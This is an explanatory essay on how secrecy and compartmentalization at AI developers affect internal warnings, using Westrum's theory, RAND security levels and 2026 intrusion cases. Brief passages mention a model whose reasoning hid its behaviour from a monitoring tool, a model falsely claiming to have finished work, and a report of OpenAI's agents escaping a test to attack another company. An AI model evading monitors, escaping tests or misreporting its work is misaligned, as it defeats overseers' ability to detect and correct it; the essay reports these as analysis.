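# Secrecy, compartmentalization and the internal flow of warnings at AI developers

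## What generative information flow and compartmentalization mean

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They keep much of what they know from outsiders, and some of it from their own staff. This includes trained models, research methods, business plans and findings that could help someone do harm. Yet researchers who study accidents in aviation, medicine and nuclear power argue that an organization is safer when bad news quickly reaches someone who can act on it. This appears to conflict with the need for secrecy. Governments have faced the same tension in nuclear, military and intelligence work since the 1940s.

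Suppose a researcher works on a restricted project that most of her company does not know about. Her team is training a model with a new design. In a test, the model does something that its written reasoning gave no hint of, and the company's monitoring tool misses it. The colleague who built that tool works in the same building, and a year ago he worked out a repair for a similar fault with an older model. She cannot describe the fault to him without describing the design, and he is not allowed to know that the project exists. She may well be unaware of his repair, since he had no reason to tell a team he has never heard of. The repair does not reach her team, even though everyone involved is competent and means well, and nobody fears punishment.

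### Westrum's three types

Ron Westrum, a sociologist at Eastern Michigan University, began classifying organizations by how they process information in 1988, and described the scheme in a 2004 paper on hospital safety. He argues that staff watch what their leaders reward and punish, come to care about the same things, and share or withhold information accordingly. In a pathological organization, leaders care about personal power, and people use information against one another. In a bureaucratic one, leaders care about rules, positions and departmental turf, and information goes through the standard channels even when those are too slow. In a generative one, leaders care about the mission, and people who have information consider who needs it now.

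DORA, a research programme on software teams that has adopted the scheme, reprints Westrum's table of contrasts. Four of them matter most for secrecy:

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messengers | punished | neglected | trained |
| Responsibility | shirked | narrow | risks shared |
| Bridging | discouraged | tolerated | encouraged |
| Failure leads to | scapegoating | justice | inquiry |

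The word "trained" in the top row is odd, but DORA takes it to mean that managers want bad news and make it safe to bring. Westrum (2021), in *Information Flow Cultures*, illustrates this attitude with a story about the Redstone rocket. A prototype had gone off course and crashed, and nobody could find the cause by analysis. Then an engineer told Wernher von Braun, who ran the project, that he had touched a circuit with a screwdriver and drawn a spark. That turned out to be the cause, and von Braun sent him a bottle of champagne. The engineer needed some courage to speak up, but he had no boundary to cross, because von Braun was his own chief and could act on what he said.

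Bridging is Westrum's word for contact and cooperation across the boundaries between units, and it depends on responsibility, the row above it. *Getting information flow* (Westrum, 2016) gives the example of a near-miss between American helicopters and fighter jets over Iraq in 1992. The near-miss came to light in a bar that the Army and the Air Force shared, so the two services did have contact. But nobody reported it, because that was nobody's job, and in a second encounter in 1994 fighter jets shot down two Black Hawks, killing 26 people.

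Westrum grades the ways an organization can respond to a sign of trouble. The worst is to suppress it. In a local fix, which ranks somewhere in the middle, the people who found the fault repair it and tell no one. A global fix repairs the fault everywhere it could occur, so what one part of the organization has learned must reach the rest. The colleague's repair in the example was a local fix. To make it global, someone would have had to apply it to every model the company was training, including one whose existence the company did not officially acknowledge.

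Westrum is concerned with the quality of communication rather than the amount. He says good information answers a question the receiver needs answered, comes in time, and comes in a form the receiver can use. The receiver may need to know things they don't know to ask about. The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit unable to form a clear image because, as Westrum tells it, technicians had made changes without clearing them with the engineers, who didn't know there was anything to ask about. His 2016 slides add that the information's "bill of lading" (the document that lists a shipment's contents) should be intact, which presumably means that information should arrive with its origin and context attached. Secrecy makes these standards hard to meet. If the researcher has to leave out the details and ask only whether anyone has seen the monitoring tool miss things, her question may reach the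 right man the same day and still be useless to him, because he would need those details to help.

The effect of generative culture on safety is less certain than its popularity suggests. In 2004 Westrum called the link between culture and safety suggestive and wanted more work before anyone treated it as established. His most striking evidence was Amy Edmondson's comparison of eight hospital departments, in which the most open one reported about ten times as many errors as the least open. But he pointed out that the number of errors a department reports does not necessarily show how many it makes. A 1986 study linked cooperation in intensive care units to lower mortality, but a follow-up failed to confirm it. DORA's finding that generative culture predicts performance concerns software delivery, not avoiding disasters. Westrum also conceded that good information flow helps an organization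 reach whatever goals it has, and safety may not be the main one.

### Compartments, clearances and silos

A compartment is a body of information open only to named people, whatever their general clearance or rank. Need-to-know is the rule that a person gets a piece of information only if their task requires it. Reading someone in means formally admitting them to a compartment.

These terms come from government secrecy, and the American rules show most clearly how they fit together. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, a person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. The order defines a need to know as a determination that the person requires the specific information for an authorized government function. For the most sensitive matters, a few senior officials may set up special access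 programs, which have stricter rules than other information at the same classification level. They may do this only if a law requires it, or if the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal rules would not protect it. The number of people with access is supposed to be "reasonably small".

A clearance is a judgement about a person, while a compartment is a list of the people allowed to see a piece of information. About 1.3 million Americans held a Top Secret clearance in 2017, far too many for the clearance to protect anything very secret by itself. The Marine Corps warns its people that when someone from another organization asks about a classified project, they must confirm that he needs to know, even if they believe he has the right clearance. A friend who used to work on the project is not entitled to hear how it is going. Rank and function do not guarantee access either.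 The Information Security Oversight Office oversees the whole classification system, but an agency head may decide that only the director, among the office's staff, can have access to an extraordinarily sensitive program.

A departmental silo looks like a compartment from outside, since in both cases one group does not know what another is doing. But no rule stops people in a silo from talking to other groups. They don't think of it, or assume somebody else has done it, and a manager can often fix this with a joint meeting. Between compartments, the same meeting would break the rules. Hoarding differs from compartmentalization because a person who withholds a fact to gain an edge over a rival could share it and prefers not to, whereas the researcher in the example would be glad to talk. Whoever set up her project drew its boundary deliberately and can say who has the right to move it. That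 makes a compartment harder to get through than a silo, but easier to review and to open on purpose. It also has an access list, which hoarding does not.

In practice the categories blur, because someone has to judge who needs to know, and an official who wants to keep a rival out can claim that the rival has no need. A CIA monograph recommended that the intelligence agencies replace all their existing compartments with a single one and draw up formal criteria of need-to-know for collectors, analysts, policymakers and others. The call for formal criteria suggests that the existing ones left much to discretion.

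At least one AI developer has adopted both the practice and the vocabulary. Under what OpenAI calls "tenting", only people read in to a project may have information about it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report based on unnamed people close to the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* gives the example of o1, codenamed Strawberry, which staff working on the model could discuss only with colleagues who also had access. One of the Financial Times' sources complained that at first "you either had everything or nothing", but added that the company later began to read people in on the particular things they needed. If access is all or nothing, the project head can consult the colleague only by telling him everything, and a cautious one will refuse. If access is divided into smaller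 parts, she might show him the fault and withhold most of the design.

Need-to-know and generative flow both depend on who needs the information, but they differ in who decides and in what happens when nobody does. In a generative organization, the person who holds a fact decides, usually on the spot, and leans towards sharing it. Under need-to-know, the holder stays silent until she has satisfied herself, or an authority, that the other person requires it. This works well enough when people can foresee who will need what. It works less well for warnings, because the person who needs one is often someone nobody had in mind when they drew up the access list.

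### The outer boundary and the inner ones

Arguments about secrecy at AI companies often conflate two kinds of boundary. An outer boundary separates the organization from competitors, the press, regulators and the public, while inner boundaries separate the organization's own people from one another. OpenAI has both. According to Gizmodo's *A top engineer reveals OpenAI's culture of secrets and chaos*, former OpenAI engineer Calvin French-Owen says that staff may not discuss their projects in detail outside the company, and that its internal chat consists of separate workspaces with layered permissions.

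Generative information flow is mainly about boundaries inside an organization. In his 2016 slides, Westrum defines information flow as a passage from someone inside the organization who knows something to whoever needs to know it. The people who need to know can also be outside the organization. In the same slides, he blames the 1994 crash of an ATR-72 airliner in Indiana on an instability that the manufacturer knew about and kept out of an earlier accident report. But a company can publish nothing for years and still be generative in most of the ways Westrum means.

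The outer and inner boundaries can vary independently because different things maintain them. Contracts, lawsuits and the threat of dismissal maintain the outer one, while the inner ones depend on access lists, managers' tempers and habit. In Westrum's account of the Citicorp tower in New York, the people involved spoke candidly among themselves about a danger they kept from the public. In 1978 a student's question led the designer, William LeMessurier, to check with the builder, who admitted using rivets instead of welds. A strong enough wind from the wrong angle could have brought the building down. Contractors welded the joints at night after the office staff had gone home, and the people in charge asked newspapers to hold the story until the repair was done. Westrum compresses the episode for a conference audience, so it serves better as an illustration than as history. The generative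 organization he has studied most closely was a naval weapons laboratory, which also kept secrets.

Information can also fail to reach the top of an organisation when no compartment blocks it. Jimmy Savile, a BBC television star, abused hundreds of women and children. After his death, the BBC, which exists to inform the public, found that his behaviour had been common knowledge in the studios while top management still believed in his image. In Westrum's reading, no one at the top wanted to hear about it.

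OpenAI claims to have the same combination as Citicorp. In October 2026, defending its dismissal of three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information, the company said that its staff debate safety every day, often critically, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The three researchers fear that the company's statements about their dismissal have discouraged open disagreement inside it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). If they are right, enforcing the company's outer boundary has also changed how people talk inside it.

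That coupling is one reason why the distinction is easier to define than to maintain in practice. Another is that organizations restrict information internally largely to keep it from getting out. Each additional person who knows a secret could leak it, fall for a phishing email or take it to a competitor. So a company that starts to worry about spies tends to restrict what its own staff can know.

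The usual way of measuring generative culture could miss the effects of compartmentalization. DORA's questionnaire asks people to rate six statements from one to seven and averages the scores, and five of the six statements are about "my team" or the collaboration it encourages. A company whose projects are sealed off from one another might score very well if people within each project are frank and friendly. DORA warns against looking only at local team cultures, and that warning would matter most at a compartmentalized company.

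### What would count as an answer

Westrum's definition requires only that information get from those who have it to those who need it, not that everyone know everything. A compartmented organization could meet it if its boundaries held back a new design but let a warning through. Some of Westrum's other language seems to rule this out. In his 2021 talk he calls the generative organization "boundaryless", and one of his 2016 slides sets the words "Information flows when barriers come down" above pictures of the Berlin Wall. Since a compartment is a barrier, no compartmented organization could be generative on that reading. But immediately after "boundaryless" he describes things moving quickly over the boundaries, which implies that boundaries exist.

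Removing barriers does not guarantee that information will flow, either. Westrum cites experiments by the psychologist Gerold Stasser on "hidden profiles", in which each member of a group knows some facts that everyone shares and some that no one else has. The groups talked mostly about the shared facts and tended not to mention the others. Open organizations lose warnings too, so a fair test of compartmentalization counts the warnings lost in a real open organization as well as those lost in a compartmented one.

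The question is whether an organization can keep internal boundaries and still get warnings to people who can act on them. Some of these people have the authority to stop the work. In the example, that is the project head, who is already read in, so the researcher can report to her without crossing a boundary. Others know how to fix the fault, and in the example the colleague who knows how is outside the project. To reach him, someone must at least suspect that his repair applies to this fault, and must have the right to read him in or to bring him the question in a form he can use. American rules allow some exceptions. When there is an imminent threat to life, an agency head may disclose classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible to receive it, provided that the agency limits the disclosure and promptly tells whoever originated the information. But an official can use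 that power only if she knows whom to tell. The company in the example succeeds if the repair reaches the model in time, even if the colleague never learns which model it was for.

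## What AI developers keep secret, and how widely it is shared inside

The researcher in the opening example could not tell her colleague about a fault, because describing it would have revealed the design of a new model. If her company had been guarding only the trained model, she could have described the fault to anyone who worked there. So how secrecy affects warnings depends on what the company is protecting. AI developers keep at least four kinds of secret: model weights, algorithmic secrets, hazardous findings, and commercial, legal or personnel matters.

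### Model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model or train it further without doing the research that produced it. Developers have to keep them from foreign intelligence services, criminals and competitors, any of whom might use an employee to get them.

A frontier model has far too many weights for anyone to memorize, so even an engineer who works with the model every day can discuss its behaviour without revealing them. To protect weights, a developer has to limit copying but can leave conversation mostly unrestricted.

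In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* for RAND, an American research institute. They graded security by the attackers it could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 most professional hackers who are not making a special effort. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by leading state-backed groups, and level 5 might plausibly stop the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most. From level 2 up, weights may be stored only on servers, not laptops. Some developers seem not to have done this. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers' own machines sometimes still held weights.

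The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the AI developers, is turning security level 5 into a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft that concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. It would assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access up to custodians of the weights. Everyone would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the American government uses for clearances, and for the top two levels the company would also interview candidates and their referees. Staff at level 3 would report foreign contacts, those at level 4 would give notice of travel, and custodians would accept restrictions on what they do after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited, and leave open whether a company could defeat a major intelligence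 service without the government's help.

The weights would sit in enclaves, isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would keep anyone from sending a model out of an enclave even if the other defences failed. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, would have to approve any operation on the weights.

These measures mostly leave staff free to talk about what the model does, but they would slow some of the work of finding faults. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a model, need direct access to the weights. They would have to run their programs in an enclave, where nobody may write code interactively and every program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs. Every terminal on the isolated network would be in a secure room that only custodians could enter without an escort.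 Taken literally, these rules would require a researcher who used the network daily to have either the highest clearance or a permanent escort. The draft also reprints a warning, from the American government standard it builds on, that requiring two people to approve an action carries its own risk when safety requires an immediate response.

### Algorithmic secrets

Algorithmic secrets are undisclosed knowledge of how to build or train models better. They include new architectures, ways to clean training data and methods that make a finished model run faster. Competitors and foreign states want them because a good method improves every later model, whereas stolen weights give the thief only one model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, says that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power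 needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. But a thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen method, so the damage from a leak depends heavily on who receives it.

Some of the most valuable methods are simple enough to reveal in conversation, without anyone copying a file. Participants in a RAND workshop pointed out that an idea like the attention mechanism, which is central to today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Such an idea also appears in code, slides and chat messages, and everyone who worked on it knows it. A developer can protect it only by limiting who knows it, which means restricting what colleagues tell one another.

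Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartments central to their scheme. They adapt the five levels to algorithmic secrets and illustrate them with an invented company, where one team has found a cheaper method for training models. Dr. Chen, who works on a different team that chooses training data, wants to know how well the method works with different mixtures of data.

| Level | Who may know the recipe | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
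|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any employee | She reads the whole recipe in the other team's files |
| 2 | Teams that need it, in their managers' judgement | Her manager asks the other team's head, who shares a summary |
| 3 | People on the compartment's access list | The compartment's owner approves a sanitized summary, and software logs the transfer |
| 4 | The same, with separate encryption keys for each compartment | Two people must approve, and her copy carries a mark that would trace a leak to her |
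| 5 | People who work in that compartment and no other | She applies through administrators, because she does not know who works there |

Dr. Chen gets an answer even at level 5, though more slowly. But she knows what to ask, and people who need a warning often don't. If the training team discovered that its recipe makes models less honest when the data contain a lot of computer code, someone on that team would have to realize that Dr. Chen's team needed to know, and start the transfer. The administrators could not spot the connection, because at level 5 they are allowed to see who is asking for what but not the technical content.

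At level 3, monitoring software raises an alert the first time one compartment sends something to another, and security staff treat requests to many compartments as a possible sign of spying. A researcher who asked other teams whether they had seen the same fault would produce the same pattern, even though Westrum wants organizations to encourage this kind of contact.

The experts RAND consulted agreed strongly that algorithmic secrets need to be compartmentalized. Most of them were security specialists, though, and RAND counted only one AI safety expert and one AI research expert among the 20. The experts disagreed about whether the higher levels of protection were worth the damage to productivity, collaboration and culture, but those who favoured strong protection generally accepted that the damage would be large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods a company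 ought to protect, but note that it can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

A company can therefore restrict access to its weights and still let all its staff discuss what is wrong with the model. It often can't do the same with algorithmic secrets, because explaining a fault may reveal part of the design. If a model claims to have finished work that it hasn't done, a tester can tell the whole company without revealing anything about how the model was trained. But if a monitoring tool fails because the new model reasons in a form the tool can't read, explaining the failure reveals a design choice.

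### Hazardous findings

A hazardous finding is one that could help people do serious harm. For example, a tester might discover that a model can guide a novice past a difficult step in making a biological weapon, and record the prompts that got it to do so. Developers need to keep such findings from people such as terrorists and lone attackers, who wouldn't need a data centre to use them. A leak would mainly harm the public.

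In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, as the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission once was. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which ideas or facts are useful for doing harm. These may already be public, but an attacker might not have known which were worth pursuing.

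These distinctions matter because a warning can often convey the idea without the data. A tester can tell the people in charge of a release that the model helps with a dangerous step in making a weapon, without saying which step or what prompts she used. They would know enough to delay the release. An engineer who has to make the model refuse such requests would probably need the prompts too. Even the bare warning becomes an attention hazard if it spreads far enough, because attackers learn from it that the model is worth asking. So the developer has to limit who hears the warning, but it can share the warning more widely than the details.

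Some AI safety organizations have written rules on secrecy. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", which meant that results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Conjecture, a London company, published an internal infohazard policy in 2022 that also limited sharing among its own staff. Conjecture mainly feared that its safety research would turn up ideas that helped others build more powerful AI sooner, so the policy treats what most companies would call algorithmic secrets as information hazards.

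Under Conjecture's procedure, staff label every internal project secret, private or public. They may share secret projects only with selected individuals and private projects only with selected groups. They may discuss public projects with anyone, but should still use discretion. Staff who are unsure ask the project's leader or an appointed infohazard coordinator.

The company justified these restrictions by calculating how likely a group is to keep a secret. If each person independently has a 99% chance of keeping it, the chance that everyone does is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, for five people and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, for a hundred. The 99% figure is only illustrative, but the calculation shows why a growing company can't rely on everyone being trustworthy.

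The policy gives employees who are unsure a named person to ask, which should help some warnings get through. But the label applies to a whole project, so a fault found in a secret project presumably starts out secret too, even if it reveals nothing dangerous, and stays secret until someone asks about it.

### Commercial, legal and personnel matters

AI developers have ordinary business secrets as well, such as launch dates, contracts, legal advice, salaries and complaints about colleagues. They keep these from competitors, journalists and opponents in lawsuits, and often from most of their own staff. A leak could spoil a deal, weaken a legal case or expose someone's private life, but it would rarely help anyone build a model. Developers again protect these secrets by limiting who knows them, though often only for a while, as with launch dates.

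These matters seldom explain a technical fault, but they can affect whether a warning comes in time. An engineer who doesn't know that her company has promised a customer a new model next week doesn't know how soon she has to raise her objection.

They can also interest a spy. In October 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, for allegedly hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described in a Reuters report that NDTV carried, he had also used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Even if he had the right to open all of those documents, the tool meant he didn't have to know where to look for them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI assistant with access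 to most of a company's files may also show restricted material to people who have no right to see it.

### What staff at OpenAI and Anthropic can see

OpenAI began tenting its projects around the summer of 2024 and tightened the practice after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025. The company also moved its most sensitive technology to computers that never connect to the internet and put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which relays a July 2025 Financial Times report. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security, not a response to any one incident, according to The Decoder.

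The complaint that staff had "everything or nothing" was about these tents, but OpenAI shared much of its code far more widely. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that it stored most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company also used to keep much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and the workplace chat service Slack. In 2023, an intruder took details about GPT-4 from Slack channels open to the whole company.

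OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the critical details of its models, such as their weights. Both accounts could be true, because a company can restrict access to the few projects it values most and leave much of its other work open to its engineers.

That combination could have helped the researcher in the opening example. If her colleague had stored his repair in a repository that every engineer could read, she might have found it and applied it to her own model without telling him anything. A compartment can keep its information from getting out while still letting the people inside see what the rest of the company shares. Finding anything used to be difficult because the monorepo was dense and complicated. AI agents can now search that much code,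 which makes an open repository more useful to researchers, but also to intruders looking for secrets.

Anthropic also restricts who knows its methods. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company tells people about a given "compute multiplier", its name for an innovation that makes training more efficient, only if they need to know. Very few people could therefore leak all the multipliers, although more could leak one. He compared this to compartmentalization at intelligence agencies.

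Staff hear much more about strategy. Founded describes a meeting called Dario Vision Quest, which 2,500 people join twice a month. Amodei spends about an hour talking them through a memo he wrote himself, covering product bets, political shocks and the company's own missteps. He also writes long posts on Slack, and employees reply at similar length. Founded's profile is admiring, and it has more on how the chief executive informs staff than on how bad news reaches him. Still, employees who think a decision is wrong know what was decided and can respond in writing.

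Conjecture calculates that 2,500 people have practically no chance of keeping a secret. Amodei presumably leaves out of these meetings anything the company could not risk leaking. Technical conversations on Slack are harder to control. In September 2026, a departing developer complained publicly that Anthropic was taking unjustified risks by discussing critical work on ordinary messaging tools, according to РБК-Україна's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*.

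### The Hacktron and Cathedral intrusions

In 2026 two groups of security researchers broke into OpenAI and Anthropic under the companies' bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Both intrusions show what someone can reach once past the outer defenses.

On 25 July, three researchers from the security company Hacktron took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They exploited a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public discussion forum and found that login tokens from the forum also worked on ChatGPT. The accounts gave them access to OpenAI's monorepo, a single repository that holds code for many projects. They proved this without having to learn anything sensitive, by using an employee's AI coding tool to propose a change to the repository (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026, *Hacking OpenAI*). OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of their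 report and paid them $6,500 (Tom's Hardware, *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*).

Accounts differ on how much they read. Tom's Hardware reports that they neither studied nor downloaded the source code. 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that they read some files through ChatGPT and stopped when they realized they might come across sensitive data. OpenAI said its review had found only limited reading. In the same account, people familiar with the monorepo say that it contains no model weights but does contain the algorithmic secrets that make OpenAI's models fast and efficient. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurance about the critical details of its models, unless the company meant something narrow by "critical".

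The researchers got in through the flaw in the forum, but how far they could go depended on what employees could open. RAND describes the same weakness at level 1, where a single stolen account exposes every team's files. In August OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, a source told Reuters. By then its own AI agents had also escaped from a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI now uses AI models to search its systems for weaknesses, including excessive permissions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Somebody still has to decide which permissions are excessive, and a safety researcher's access to another team's code may look unnecessary even though it could let her find a fault there.

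The intrusion at Anthropic came to light in October. Researchers from Cathedral Systems, a startup founded by former staff of the US government's cost-cutting office DOGE, spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then used AI agents to attack the business software that Anthropic buys from other firms, and the agents got in within 12 hours. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, including some in which staff discussed the company's most advanced models.

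Anthropic said Cathedral had reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and had not obtained source code or model weights. It also said that its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. The company accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, according to Inc. Russia. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Both sides have an interest in how serious this sounds, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the government and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed the findings and called them serious.

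The Anthropic case is weaker evidence of wide internal sharing than the OpenAI one, because neither TechRadar nor Inc. Russia reports how many employees could read the Slack channels. Neither group of researchers obtained weights, but they did reach code, chat and meeting transcripts, where staff explain their work to one another and many warnings would appear. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* quotes OpenAI's November announcement that Cathedral's researchers would also help to test its defences.

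## The argument that secrecy and generative flow conflict

The Hacktron and Cathedral intrusions gave OpenAI and Anthropic good reason to restrict what their own staff can read. If Westrum is right about how warnings reach people, a company that locks away its code and chat becomes safer from thieves and less safe from its own mistakes. The argument that the two aims conflict has four steps:

1. Many hazards show only when someone combines facts that different units hold.
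2. Nobody can say in advance who will need which fact, yet need-to-know presupposes that somebody can.
3. Compartments make it costly to cross a boundary, and the organization may punish people who do.
4. So people stop bridging, and warnings stall.

The first three steps are claims about how organizations work. The fourth is an inference from them, and it could be wrong even if all three are true.

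### Facts that nobody has put together

The hidden-profile experiments that Westrum cites test a small-scale version of the first premise. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 facts. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, his two rivals each had four good and four bad, and the remaining facts were neutral. The students read the descriptions, handed them back and met in groups of four to decide.

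In 18 of the groups, every member had read the full profiles, and 83% of these groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member had read all of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones. The four members together still had all eight, and the researchers had warned them that they might not all have the same information, but only 18% of these groups chose A. In the version that made candidate B look best to everyone, discussion made matters worse by raising B's support from 61% of the students to 75%.

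Stasser and Titus explain this partly by how facts come up in conversation. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a group of four has a 76% chance of hearing a fact that all four know and a 30% chance of hearing one that only one member knows. People also tend to bring up points that favour the candidate they already prefer.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in 2012. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarizes their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different facts than when everyone had all of them. Larger groups talked longer but spent more of the discussion on what everyone already knew. *Zoom and its Discontents* cites a study in which medical teams made more wrong diagnoses when the relevant facts were split among them.

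These groups had no compartments, however. The students were free to tell each other anything, and most still missed the best candidate. Before they talked, 25% of the students in one split version and 21% in the other already preferred A, so the groups did no better than their members had done alone. The experiments therefore show the harm from dividing knowledge, which every organization of a thousand specialists has to do, rather than from rules against sharing it. No laboratory could match the fully informed groups, because nobody can learn everything a thousand colleagues know.

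Conversation may help more with a technical fault than it did in Stasser and Titus's experiment, for which they deliberately chose a question with no demonstrably right answer. If the researcher in the opening example could compare notes with her colleague, they could try his repair and see whether it worked.

Disagreement may help as well. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 135 groups of three made a hiring decision with the facts split in a similar way. Groups whose members all first favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the right one, and groups that started out divided did better. Stasser and Titus had looked for the same effect and not found it.

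The experiments don't show how often real hazards take this form, because the experimenters split the facts on purpose. Some hazards don't take it. The engineer who drew a spark from the Redstone rocket only had to report what he had done himself. The first premise is true of some hazards, including the one in the opening example, but its claim that there are "many" is a guess.

### Who will need the fact

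In the opening example, the fault had not yet appeared when the access list was drawn up, so whoever wrote the list could not have known that the colleague's repair was a reason to include him. People are most likely to notice that two facts are related when they know both, and compartments are designed to limit how many people do.

Organizations can lose warnings in this way without keeping anything secret on purpose. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, despite evidence that rubber seals in its booster rockets could fail. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, raised concerns. But as Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarizes her account, the organization's structure kept the relevant information from coming together in one place, and by then people had come to treat the problem with the seals as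 normal. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" to describe how specialization and hierarchy hide information even when nobody intends it.

Her account supports the second premise, since it shows how hard it is to get facts to the people who need them. It also suggests that removing compartments would not solve the problem. Someone who holds a fact in a generative organization can't predict who will need it any better than a security officer can. They can only tell more people, who then have more to read. If each of 1,000 employees sent everyone else one warning a day, each would receive 999 a day.

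Need-to-know may also work if someone foresees only the kind of fact, rather than the particular fact. A company could decide today that any failure of a monitoring tool must be reported to whoever maintains the tool, whichever project it happened in. That rule would have helped the researcher without anyone having to predict the particular fault. The people writing such rules would have to consider only 45 pairs among ten projects, compared with 499,500 pairs among 1,000 people. The rule would not help with a kind of hazard nobody had thought of, so the second premise is true for those hazards but too strong for others.

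### What it costs to ask

Dr. Chen, in RAND's invented company, knew what she was asking for, but an employee with only a hunch has to go through the same approvals without knowing whether there is anything to find. Suppose one hunch in 20 is right. If the employee can ask a colleague in five minutes, each useful answer takes less than two hours. If every question requires a day of paperwork, each useful answer takes 20 working days, and the employee will probably stop asking.

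She may also fear for her job if she guesses wrong about what she is allowed to say. Jana Costas and Christopher Grey argue in *Secrecy at Work* (2016) that secrecy also shapes how people see themselves and one another. Sharing a secret binds the people who know it, and being let in gives them status. If so, the researcher might say nothing out of loyalty to her team, or because she likes belonging to it, even where the rules would let her speak. Her colleague might take his exclusion as a slight and stop offering help.

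Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, gives a further reason to doubt that lighter penalties would be enough. She criticizes regulators who rely on punishment for assuming that people weigh the consequences before they act. People's surroundings also shape how they interpret a situation. Someone who has spent two years on a closed project may never think of asking an outsider, and so never consider the penalty.

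But loyalty can also help warnings flow. People who trust one another, and know that what they say will stay within the group, may admit mistakes they would hide from a larger audience. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, is the standard example of free discussion within a closed site. Clear rules can also reduce fear, since someone who knows what she may say is safer than someone at a nominally open company who has to guess. And a company that punishes people for taking a design out of a compartment could also punish them for failing to report a fault. The third premise therefore fits badly run compartments better than compartments in general.

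The first three steps do not fully support the fourth. Even if most staff stop talking across boundaries, a few people could pass information across for them. A cross-cleared reviewer, for example, is admitted to many compartments to look for problems that span them. Staff could also send a sanitized report, which is a warning rewritten to leave out the protected details while keeping what the recipient needs in order to act. Such exchanges would mostly happen in writing, which need not make them worse. *Zoom and its Discontents* reports that, in Lu, Yuan and McLeod's analysis, groups that communicated by computer shared their unique facts and made decisions as well as groups that met in person.

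### A worked example

A hypothetical laboratory roughly illustrates the possible benefits and drawbacks of reviewers. It has 1,000 staff in ten equal compartments. Each compartment holds one important secret, and its staff know everything in it. To notice a hazard, someone must know two particular facts, each equally likely to be in any compartment.

The second fact has a 1 in 10 chance of being in the same compartment as the first. With no contact between compartments, the laboratory would miss nine out of ten such hazards. If a hazard depended on three facts, the chance that all three would be in the same compartment would be 1 in 100.

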